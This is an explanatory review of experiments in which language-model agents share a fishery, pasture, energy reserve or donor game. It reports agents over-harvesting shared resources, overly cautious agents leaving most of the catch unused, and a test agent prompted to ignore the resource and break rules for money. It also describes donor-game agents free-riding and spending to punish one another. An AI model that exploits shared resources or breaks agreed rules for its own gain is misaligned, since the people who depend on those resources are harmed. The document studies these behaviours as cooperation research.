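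Survival can also hide excessive caution. GPT-4o preserved the lake in all five runs, but each of its agents caught only 71 tons in a year, when 120 were available. In another conversation, after a group of GPT-4 agents had caught 49 tons in total, one proposed a collective limit of 40. This would have cut the group's catch by about a fifth without increasing the stock after regrowth, because 50 tons left in the lake are already enough to refill it. A group this careful can pass the survival test even if its arithmetic is quite poor.

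### Conversation and the selfish newcomer

The agents can make no binding agreements and have no way to fine each other, so all they can do about an overfisher is talk. To find out how much this helps, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for Qwen-110B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. (Their tables for this test say GPT-4, but the baseline figures are those of GPT-4-turbo.)

They then measured over-use, the share of catches above the sustainability threshold. The researchers report that it increased by 22% without conversation, meaning percentage points. In their tables, the average rises from 23.6% to 45.0%, or 21.4 points. Over-use rose in nine of the twelve combinations of model and story and fell in the other three, all of which used Qwen-110B.

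The effect on survival was much weaker. On average the resource lasted one month less without discussion, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.109). It lasted longer in five of the twelve combinations, equally long in two and for less time in five. Two of the declines were large, from 10.2 months to 2.3 for Claude 3 Opus in the pasture and from 9.2 to 2.4 for GPT-4o in the river. In the fishery, the resource did not run out sooner without discussion for any model.

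The two results are compatible because over-use measures how many catches exceed the threshold, not by how much. In the fishery without conversation, GPT-4o exceeded it in 32% of its catches and still preserved the lake in every run. Llama 3 8B had an over-use figure of only 14% on the river but destroyed it in the first month of every run. Conversation clearly made the better models more careful, but the evidence that it saved the resource comes mainly from a few combinations.

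The researchers had GPT-4 sort each of the agents' utterances into categories, and its labels matched a human's in 72% of a sample of 100. On average, 62% of the utterances were negotiation, meaning attempts to persuade, to reach agreement or to object. Most of the rest shared information or proposed solutions. Excuses and punishments together made up at most 3% of utterances for any model in any story. GPT-4o negotiated most, in about 80% of its utterances, and also lasted longest, while Qwen-110B mostly exchanged information in the pasture and the river. The comparison covers only four models, so it is weak evidence that negotiation helps agents last longer.

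In the newcomer test, four agents shared the resource for three months before a fifth joined, with a prompt telling it that it only wanted money, didn't care whether any fish remained and would break rules to succeed. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from its usual 53.3% to 33.3%. The fishery still survived in all five runs, but survival fell from one run in five to none in the pasture and from two in five to none in the river. The river collapsed after 3.4 months on average, almost as soon as the newcomer arrived.

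This is three lost runs out of 15, in versions that GPT-4o usually lost anyway. The test also changed the four residents' prompts to tell them that they cared about their village and its people. If this made them more cooperative, the newcomer's true effect was larger than the measured effect.

One of the published conversations suggests how the fishery could survive. The newcomer had taken 40 of the 80 tons caught that month, which left 20 in the lake. When a resident raised this politely, the newcomer admitted that it had been aggressive and offered to work out a sustainable plan, despite instructions not to care about the lake's future. The residents' norm may have held mainly because the model behind the newcomer gives way when challenged, and an opponent scripted to keep taking 40 tons would have been a harder test. After that month's catch, the lake would regrow to only 40 tons, and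 to refill it within two months the fishermen would have to catch nothing in the first month and 6 tons each in the second.

### Four tests of understanding

To explain why some models did better, Piatti and colleagues gave them four kinds of short questions about the three stories, with 150 problems of each kind per story. They then compared the average scores with survival time. The comparison uses R², the share of the variation in survival time that a straight line through the scores accounts for. The published figures appear below, next to the values that an ordinary fitted line gives for the same data:

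| What the model had to do | Published R² | R² with an ordinary line |
|---|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock when everyone takes a stated amount | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Choose how much to take this month | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Calculate the threshold, told that all take the same | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Calculate the threshold without being told this | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The columns differ because the published values match the paper's tables only if the fitted line is forced through zero months at zero accuracy. Such a line is hard to justify, since no model can score below one month. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of 0.83 for the last test, which squares to 0.69 and agrees with the line fitted without that constraint.

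The strongest of these relations, the one for the second test, is also the least informative. For this test, the researchers reused the prompt that asks agents for their catch in the simulation, set the stock to a random value, and counted any catch up to the threshold as correct. Models that take too much when asked once would be expected to take too much when asked every month. A selfish model that understood the lake perfectly could also fail this test, so the score mixes capability with disposition.

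The other three tests are closer to pure arithmetic, although the first also has a flaw. In its river version, models have to say how polluted the water will be, but the published formula for the correct answer gives the amount of clean water. If the researchers scored the answers with that formula, they marked models wrong for answering the question as written. GPT-3.5 scored 91% on the pasture version and 6% on the river version.

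Piatti and colleagues interpret the last test as a measure of whether a model can form beliefs about other agents. The model must give the most that "each fisherman can catch" while keeping the stock at its present level. The answer is again a tenth of the stock. To reach it, the model has to assume that all the fishermen catch the same amount, which the question leaves unstated, but making that assumption is easier than predicting what particular partners will do.

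The correlations also depend largely on four models, Qwen-110B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, because most of the points have low scores and a survival time of only one or two months. These four differ from the rest in many ways besides their skill with thresholds, including size, cost and training, so any test that strong models pass and weak models fail would correlate with survival here.

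What the scores do support is a minimum requirement. No model that averaged below 40% on the last test lasted even two months on average. But passing was not enough, as two models demonstrate:

| Model and story | Calculates the threshold when told that all take the same | Chooses a sustainable catch | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, fishery | 100% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, pasture | 97% | 0% | 1.0 |
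| Llama 3 70B, river | 97% | 3% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, fishery | 98% | 35% | 9.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, pasture | 100% | 13% | 10.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, river | 100% | 10% | 1.0 |

Llama 3 70B could calculate the limit almost perfectly but emptied the resource in the first month of every run. Claude 3 Opus calculated it equally well for the pasture and the river, but preserved the pasture for ten months and the river for one. Poor arithmetic can't explain either result. GPT-4 similarly predicted that its partner would alternate in the Battle of the Sexes but didn't act on the prediction. A model may be able to answer a question and still not consider it when choosing an action.

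### Telling the agents the limit

Piatti and colleagues also tried to improve the agents' behaviour using an idea from research on moral judgement. The idea, called universalization, is that people often decide whether an act is acceptable by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than F tons. F was the sustainability threshold for each agent, recalculated every month.

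Across the 14 models in this test, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and the mean survival rate rose from about 8% to 37%. Claude 3 Haiku, which had emptied the lake in the first month of every run, preserved it in all five runs with the statement. Llama 3 70B did the same in the fishery and the river. The statement helped less in the pasture, where Llama 3 70B's runs still collapsed in the first month, and it did not change Llama 2 13B's survival.

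*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) motivates the intervention with the idea that agents may fail to cooperate because they can't predict the long-term consequences of their actions. The improvement fits this explanation, but the statement both invites the agent to think about everyone's behaviour and gives it the number it would otherwise have to calculate. The experiment doesn't test the moral question and the number separately.

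GPT-4o's catches suggest that much of the effect came from giving agents the exact limit. Its agents were already preserving the lake in the fishery, but their catch rose from 71 tons each over the year to 117. A moral appeal to restraint is unlikely to make agents that are already careful catch 64% more, whereas knowing the exact limit would. GPT-4-turbo's agents never exceeded the limit, and their catch likewise rose from 109 tons each to 120, the most that constant fishing at the limit can yield.

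Haiku and Llama 3 70B probably needed the statement for different reasons. Haiku got the threshold right in only 9% of the fishery questions, even when told that everyone took the same amount, so the statement gave it information it couldn't work out itself. Llama 3 70B could work out the threshold every time, so for that model the statement acted more like a reminder that the limit mattered to the decision. The researchers' explanation that models can't foresee the collapse fits Haiku well, but to fit Llama it must be broadened to include not thinking of the collapse at the right moment.

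Both are still broadly failures of understanding, and the payoffs give some reason to prefer this explanation to greed. The agents' stated goal was long-run income, but most of the failed runs ended in the first month, and a group that empties the lake immediately leaves each member with 20 tons instead of 120. A shrewd free-rider would take slightly more than its share while the others held back, because that would raise its long-run income, whereas emptying the lake would lower it.

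Distrust is harder to rule out as a cause of collapse. An agent that expects its partners to take everything needs a reason to expect restraint, even if it understands the arithmetic. A statement about what happens if everyone takes more than F might provide that reason, because all five agents receive it and F is an obvious amount to settle on. Every run uses five copies of one model, so all five agents would probably share any misunderstanding or distrust, and either could empty the lake.

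Scripted partners could separate these explanations. If the prompt said that the other four fishermen would take a tenth of the stock every month whatever happened, distrust could not explain why an agent still emptied the lake. An agent that correctly calculated a limit of 10 tons and then took 11 or 12 would be knowingly free-riding. This was rare in GovSim's successful runs. GPT-4-turbo exceeded the threshold in only 0.5% of its fishery catches, even though a small excess would have benefited it. But the mayor announced every catch, and the other four agents were copies with the same habits, so the runs did not test whether it would show restraint with partners it could safely exploit.

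## Later shared-resource experiments with newer models

In GovSim's original runs, only a few of the strongest models of the time kept the lake's fish from running out. Researchers have since repeated the fishing experiment with newer models and built similar games, and capability now predicts less reliably whether the shared resource survives. At least one fairly small model preserves the fish stock, while one from the Claude 4.5 generation still depletes it in two or three simulated months.

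### Repeating the fishery

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, researchers at the University of Amsterdam reran the fishery three times per model. They retested eight of the original models and added DeepSeek-V3 (a large open model), GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models. The fishery lasted twelve months in every run with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, but averaged no more than two months with any of the other nine models.

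The three successful models were not equally good at fishing. GPT-4-turbo's agents caught the maximum of 120 tons each over the year and DeepSeek-V3's caught 119, but GPT-4o's again caught only 71. (Some catches reported for the failing models can't be right. Llama 2 7B is listed at 30 tons per agent in a single month, although five agents can average at most 20 from a 100-ton lake.)

The first month's harvest largely predicted whether a group would survive. Groups that collapsed had typically taken more than 70% of the stock in that harvest, while groups that survived had taken no more than about 50%. A group can still recover from a 70% harvest. The remaining 30 tons regrow to 60, and if the agents then take only 2 tons each, the lake is full again a month later. The first harvest is a good predictor because the agents make it before they have talked to each other, so it shows whether the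 model has worked out the sustainable limit for itself.

### One weak model among strong ones

The researchers also mixed models within a group, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak one because its own groups always emptied the lake in the first month:

| Group | Runs that survived | Mean months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
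| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 |

GPT-4o-mini took advice readily. In one conversation, it had caught 20 tons while the other four agents caught 10 each, and it agreed to 10 as soon as a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed that limit. But the advice can only come after the first harvest, and by then groups with three or four overfishers had few fish left.

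The last row is more surprising, since GPT-4-turbo had a perfect record with its own copies. The limit of 10 tons may be part of the reason. After a first month like the one in that conversation, the lake regrows to only 80 tons, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each. A group that keeps catching 10 tons each empties the lake in the fourth month, which is about when the GPT-4-turbo groups failed. More than two thirds of their catches were above the threshold, as expected if they kept to the 10-ton limit. GPT-4-turbo never faced a depleted lake with its own copies, so those runs did not test whether it could restore one.

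### Japanese prompts and household trash

Translating the prompts into Japanese changed survival very little. DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months, GPT-4o eleven and GPT-4o-mini one, but DeepSeek-V3's agents became more cautious, catching 86 tons each instead of 119.

Changing the story had a much larger effect. In a new version, five housemates share a home where trash builds up, and each decides how much to take out, which takes time. The house becomes unlivable if the trash reaches 100 units. Eight of eleven models lasted all twelve months in every run, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, which had always failed in the lake version.

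The researchers suggest loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possibility is that the smaller models tend to name large numbers. That habit would empty the lake but keep the house clean, even if the models understood neither task, because the lake is ruined by taking too much and the house by cleaning too little. Their success with trash is therefore weak evidence that they can show restraint.

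### Models trained to reason

Two other replications tested models with reasoning training. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) added Phi-4, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and a distilled version of R1, meaning a smaller model trained on R1's output. It found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sustained the resource, even though Llama 3 70B, which is five times as large, had emptied it in the first month of every original run.

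This is the opposite of the result in the public goods game, where reasoning models cooperated less. The main thing to reason about in the fishery is the sustainable limit, whereas in a public goods game it is the advantage of free-riding.

The original experiment by Piatti and colleagues left open whether their universalization statement worked because of its moral idea or because of the number it gave. Silverio et al. attribute most of the improvement to the number. Other prompts with explicit numerical guidance also worked better than abstract ethical ones. Van Erven and colleagues add that older models benefit greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones cope better when the limit is only implied.

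A prompt can also improve results without giving the limit. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning instructions in GovSim with no communication. The total gain was 207 when agents predicted what the others would do and responded to that, and 400 when each agent used its public role and the shared situation to work out a division of labour. Identical agents that try to predict each other tend to reason the same way and then all adjust in the same direction.

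### Eight models from 2025 and 2026

The most recent survival figures come from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, which ran each of eight models five times. Its standard lake has GovSim's size and growth rate, but every agent also needs 7 tons a month. An agent that falls short and has no savings leaves the game for good. These are the results without any power to make binding rules:

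| Model | Lake lasted 12 months | Lasted and nobody starved | Mean months | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10.0 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 11.0 | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 11.8 | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 12.0 | 88% |
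| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 12.0 | 59% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 8.4 | 56% |

The lake lasted in 29 of 40 runs, far more often than the original fishery, which lasted in 16 of 80. Newer models may explain much of the difference, but the new rule probably helped too. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups caught 420 tons in total, exactly 7 tons per agent per month. The agents seem to have treated the amount they needed to survive as a target, which happens to be sustainable on this lake.

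A harder version of the game supports this reading. The lake's capacity shrinks to 65 tons, so the five agents can all survive the year only if they build up savings while fish are plentiful. GPT-5.4 Mini failed in all five runs. Its groups lasted eight months and caught almost exactly 7 tons per agent each month, so they apparently didn't adjust their catch as the lake declined. Across all eight models, only two of 40 groups finished this version without any agent starving.

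The newer models also fail differently. Weak models in the original experiment often tried to take everything at once, but in the new runs a single agent took more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most about 1% of cases. Haiku 4.5's groups instead exceeded the limit moderately every month, and their results are roughly what catches of 13 or 14 tons each would produce. Mistral Large 3's groups caught too little. They never exceeded the limit, so the lake stayed full, but on average more than three of the five agents starved. Those agents must have chosen to catch less than 7 tons when more was available.

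As with GPT-4o in the original fishery, survival rates are a poor measure of how well a group used the lake. Sonnet 4.5's groups survived less often than GPT-5.4 Mini's but caught about 550 tons on average, because they fished much closer to the limit. Survival rates also don't measure how a group divided the fish. In *Kant-Q* (2026), a group of simple trained programs with no language model kept GovSim's lake going for twelve months and caught 113 tons each on average, but shared the catch quite unequally.

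Sonnet clearly did better than the cheaper Haiku, as Claude 3 Opus had done better than the cheaper Claude 3 models. The other three families show no consistent advantage for the larger model, and with five runs each, a difference of one or two runs means little. Haiku's groups had no successes without binding rules, but four out of five succeeded when the agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them. Across all models, the number of groups that lasted with nobody starving rose from 21 to 30 of 40, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.211).

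No published GovSim result appears to cover a current flagship model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the stronger models with published survival figures, but newer Claude models have replaced it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It is unknown whether the best models of late 2026 would keep the lake's fish stock from collapsing.

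### An energy reserve that could have lasted

A survival rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the resource could have supported, because agents can run short through scarcity as well as through a failure to cooperate. In the harshest version of the eight-model experiment, the lake eventually yields 28 tons a month while the five agents need 35. None of the 40 groups without binding rules kept everyone fed, but fishing alone could not have fed all five agents.

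In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model act as electricity users who also generate power and share an energy reserve. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night, though it can switch off up to 3 kWh of that use. If every agent stores its whole surplus in its own battery, each is still 2.75 kWh short of its full need, so the group needs 11 kWh a night from the reserve. When the reserve runs short, the agents have to buy expensive power from the grid.

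The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts with 30. Leaving aside wear, which gradually lowers its capacity, a reserve containing S kWh gains

rS(1 − S/60)

each day. This inflow is greatest when the reserve is half full, at 15r, and falls to nothing when it is full or empty. The researchers changed r so that the peak inflow was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh, while demand stayed at 11. In the last two conditions, agents that never cut back will eventually drain the reserve.

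The agents could not communicate. They were prompted to keep their own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted, but were not told that it would last 24 rounds. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 each played ten runs per condition at low reasoning effort.

The main measure, the reserve gap, is the average shortfall below half capacity, as a share of half capacity. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half and 1 if it is always empty. The researchers compared the models with two computed benchmarks. In the first, a social planner picks one policy for all four users to maximise their combined service. In the second, open access, each user picks the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. Both benchmarks penalise grid power twice as heavily as switching off the same amount of demand, and both discount later rounds by a factor γ, much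 like δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Reserve gap at a peak inflow of | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Social planner, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, γ = 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
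| Open access, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

All three models preserved the reserve when inflow could match demand and overdrew it otherwise. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs ended with an effectively empty reserve.

The planner's result means this was avoidable, and the agents needed to cut back only slightly. At a peak inflow of 9.17 kWh, the group is short by 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh per agent, less than a sixth of what each can switch off. But if nobody cuts back, the reserve falls below half, the inflow shrinks and the nightly shortage grows.

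Grok-4.3 seems to have made no such cut. Under the published rules, agents that store their whole surplus, switch nothing off and draw whatever they still lack will request 1.11 times the peak inflow over the first twelve rounds. They will empty the reserve in about round 14. Grok-4.3's groups also requested 1.11 times the peak and emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average. GPT-5.4-mini's groups requested 1.04 times the peak, which is closer to a sustainable level, and lasted until about round 20.

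Restraint would have left the agents with more energy even within the 24 rounds. They would have had to cut their use by about 45 kWh in total, whereas agents that empty the reserve in round 14 lose about 110 kWh from it over the last ten rounds.

### Is impatience the explanation?

The open-access benchmark, unlike the planner's, shows that selfishness alone doesn't explain the collapse. With γ at 0.95, selfish users also preserve the reserve, because each expects to need it later. At γ = 0.90 they drain it, and the models' reserve gaps fall between those for 0.90 and 0.92. Service twelve rounds ahead counts for 54% of present service at 0.95 but 28% at 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, though they don't claim that the models discount the future at these rates.

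Another test supports that caution. The researchers made the reserve refill quickly and raised demand to keep scarcity the same. The models' gaps rose to between 0.63 and 0.72, whereas open access at γ = 0.90 gives a gap of only 0.19. A model that looked moderately impatient in the first test would have to be much more impatient in this one, so no fixed level of patience fits both results.

The agents may also have misunderstood how the reserve refills. Their prompt contained the phrase "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which is true only while the reserve is more than half full. Below that level, drawing it down further reduces the inflow. Each prompt gave the current level and the expected inflow but no history, so an agent could not see that both had been falling. In GovSim, by contrast, the agents playing fishermen were told that their fish would double. Bracale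 Syrnikov and colleagues accept that poor planning, a partial understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same result.

More reasoning helped only one of the three models. With high reasoning effort in the scarcest condition, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. Grok-4.3's gap barely changed, and GPT-5.4-mini's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

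## The donor game played over ten generations of agents

The fishery and energy experiments required agents to understand how a shared stock regrows, whereas in a donor game, whether giving benefits the giver depends on the giver's reputation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of language-model agents play this game for ten generations, with the most successful agents advising new ones. Groups built on one model tended to give more over the generations, while groups built on another model from the same period gave less and less.

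### Why a good reputation must survive a refusal

Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for helping someone because it makes third parties more likely to help you. Suppose a donor gives up c and the recipient gains b, with b greater than c. In the simplest model, image scoring, every gift raises the donor's public score and every refusal lowers it, and donors give only to recipients with a high enough score. Someone who refuses keeps c, but loses b if the next donor knows about the refusal. If donors know a recipient's score with probability q, giving is the better choice when qb > c.

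A weakness of image scoring is that a donor who refuses a known free-rider loses as much standing as one who refuses a generous person, so it is safer to give to everybody. When there are no free-riders, people who give to everybody earn as much as people who follow image scoring, so they can become more common. Once there are enough of them, free-riders can profit from their gifts.

The remedy is to take the recipient's reputation into account when judging the donor. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) compares four norms, which give the donor these reputations:

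| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, a donor can refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation and still keep a good one, which theorists call justified punishment. According to Vallinder and Hughes, eight types of norm can keep cooperation stable when reputations can only be good or bad, and all eight include justified punishment. These norms require more information than image scoring because an observer judging a refusal must also know how the recipient had behaved.

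### Twelve agents and six survivors

Each group had 12 agents, all using the same model: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, cheap Google model. Every agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a program paired the agents at random and made one of each pair the donor. The donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. Agents switched roles each round. The prompt gave agents the goal of finishing with as many units as possible and included the fact that the best-performing half would survive. It omitted the number of rounds, which ruled out backward induction.

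Before playing, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, which appeared in all its later prompts. When it was the donor, it also saw up to three earlier gifts: the share of its holding that A, the current recipient, had given to another agent, B, in the previous round; what B had given to C the round before; and what C had given the round before that. The donor could then tell whether A had been stingy towards a generous agent or a stingy one.

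Vallinder and Hughes wanted to prevent agents from repaying each other, and write that no two agents ever met twice. That cannot be strictly true, because roles alternate, so each agent can meet only the six agents in the opposite role over twelve rounds. But the prompt did not list what a donor had received from whom, so agents had little opportunity to repay anyone in particular.

Each generation played the game twice, because whoever receives in the last round has an advantage. The six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote a modified version as its own.

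### What the final holdings measure

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the average number of units per agent at the end of the game. If every donor gives everything, six agents drop from 10 units to 0 in round one and the other six rise to 30, for an average of 15. In each later round, the agents who hold all the units give them away, and the recipients get double. The average therefore doubles in each of the remaining 11 rounds:

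15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720.

The average grows much more slowly when donors keep something back. If a donor with x units gives the share f to a recipient with y units, they end the round with (1 − f)x and y + 2fx. Repeating this calculation for twelve rounds, with every donor giving the same share, produces these averages:

| Share given each time | Average final holding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
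| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 90% | 12,996 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

The measure magnifies differences in generosity. Agents that give three quarters of their units end up almost nine times as rich as agents that give half, but still reach only 11% of the maximum.

With five runs per model, average holdings rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined for GPT-4o. The ranking held when the researchers multiplied gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. The host of Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with both researchers, gave rough figures of 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a few hundred for Gemini and almost nothing for GPT-4o. If all agents gave the same share, they would reach Claude's figures by giving about three quarters each time, and Gemini's by giving somewhat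 under half.

### Strategies from the first and tenth generations

Vallinder and Hughes published example strategies from the first and last generations. A first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40% at first and then the average of the gifts in the chain, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. A tenth-generation Claude agent planned to start at 62%. After that, it would take a weighted average of the gifts in the chain (76% for A's, 19% for B's and 5% for C's), add 19 percentage points, and give at most 89%. If A had given less than 24%, the agent would give much less, but never under 25%.

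GPT-4o's strategies developed in the opposite direction. The first-generation example starts at 20%, then adds 10 points if the recipient gave more than half and subtracts 10 if it gave less, with a minimum of 10%. The tenth-generation example starts at 6% and increases only if an agent in the chain gave more than half.

Working through these rules for a group in which all twelve agents follow the same one, and ignoring small random adjustments, gives the following:

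| Strategy | First gift | Gift after a few rounds | Average final holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, generation 1 | 40% | 40% | 172 |
| Claude, generation 10 | 62% | 89% | about 9,700 |
| GPT-4o, generation 1 | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| GPT-4o, generation 10 | 6% | 6% | 14 |

The real groups mixed twelve strategies, so these are not predictions of their scores. Under Claude's early rule, donations stay at their starting level, while its later rule raises them to the limit. Neither GPT-4o rule can start cooperation among its own copies, because no agent ever gives the 50% that would trigger an increase.

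Claude's later rule also makes free-riding unprofitable. An agent that gives nothing keeps the 89% of its holding that it would have given, but its next donor gives it 25% of the donor's holding instead of 89%. Since gifts double, the agent loses 128% of that donor's holding, and the donor will usually be the richer of the two because it has just received a gift.

But the rule does not allow for justified punishment. Suppose A gave 30%, and C had earlier given 80%. If B had also given 80%, A was stingy towards a generous agent and receives 61%. If B had given only 10%, A had a good reason to hold back, yet it receives 48%. B's stinginess lowers what A receives instead of excusing A's small gift. The two other tenth-generation Claude strategies in the paper also take a weighted average of earlier gifts, although one of them subtracts 8 points when gifts along the chain are falling, which works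 partly in the opposite direction.

In another test, Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain to a single gift, and Claude's cooperation increased by less. They suggest that the longer chain either allowed more complex norms or let agents see how generous the group was overall. The published rules fit the second explanation better. If those rules are typical, Claude's groups had found a generous form of image scoring, and ten generations may have been too few for its known weakness to matter.

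### Two failures in five runs

Cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. The average gift in the first generation was 44% and 47% in those runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group is bound to end in mutual defection if its initial generosity falls below some threshold.

Claude's early strategies make it plausible that initial generosity affects the outcome, because agents that copy the average gift will keep giving little if the first gifts are small. But the evidence is thin, because even if initial generosity had no influence, the two failures would be the two runs with the least generous starts one time in ten. The ten further Claude runs plotted in the supplement could test this properly, but the paper gives first-generation gifts only for the original five. Three successes in five are also compatible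 with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the paper's description of Claude as reliably cooperative is too strong.

### Selection or a habit of rewriting

The rise in Claude's giving looks like evolution, in which generous agents prosper and pass on their strategies, though the game does not especially favour them. Agents survive by being richer than the others, and a gift of 10 units makes a rival 20 units richer, so generous agents can survive only if other donors reward them enough. In six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak.

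Another explanation is that Claude tends to make a strategy more generous when rewriting it. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Giving could therefore rise with Claude and fall with GPT-4o even if the program chose the survivors at random.

Nobody appears to have run that control for the donor game, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included one for a different task in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Groups of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems, and rewritten copies of other agents' prompts replaced the prompts of agents that dropped out. When the program chose both the departing agents and the prompts to copy at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. The change was not statistically significant across ten runs (p = 0.117),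 but without the control, a reader could have mistaken such a rise for adaptation.

### Costly punishment

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units, so punishment removes three units from the group for every unit spent. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them too. Compared with the ordinary game, Claude's average holdings rose and more of its runs improved over the generations. Gemini's average holdings fell substantially, and GPT-4o's barely changed.

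Gemini punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o in 1.65% and Claude in 0.06%. Gemini's losses are easy to understand, because its agents kept destroying each other's units. Claude's gain is harder to explain. Five runs of ten generations contain 7,200 encounters if both games in each generation count, so 0.06% is about four acts of punishment, too few to have disciplined many free-riders. The threat alone may have made agents more generous, since an effective deterrent rarely has to be used. The extra sentences in the prompt could also have changed the strategies agents wrote at the start. And Claude's runs varied so much without punishment that the five runs with punishment could have turned out better by luck.

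### Capability or disposition?

The more expensive models did not always do better, although price is a rough guide to capability. One run cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, yet Gemini's groups ended up richer than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o could cooperate with its own copies in at least one other setting, as it had the highest survival rate in the original GovSim study. Hughes said in the interview that he had half expected all the models to behave alike, because their developers were competing on the same benchmarks.

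Models of the same period can behave very differently in the donor game, even when benchmark scores would not have separated them. Comparing these three models can't establish how capability affects cooperation, though, because they come from different companies and also differ in training.

In informal trials with other prompts, Vallinder found that GPT-4o's agents cooperated when explicitly told to. He found it surprisingly hard to increase their cooperation much by only reminding them that others would return it. Giving all agents a personality likely to favour cooperation had a strong effect, but GPT-4o's groups still did not improve from one generation to the next. These results suggest that GPT-4o's problem was not just a failure to see how cooperation would benefit its agents. Vallinder described the trials as unsystematic, and other models may respond differently. Jung, Oh and colleagues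 (2026) found in *SODE* that a brief reminder to maximise total points over all rounds made several small reasoning models more reciprocal in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

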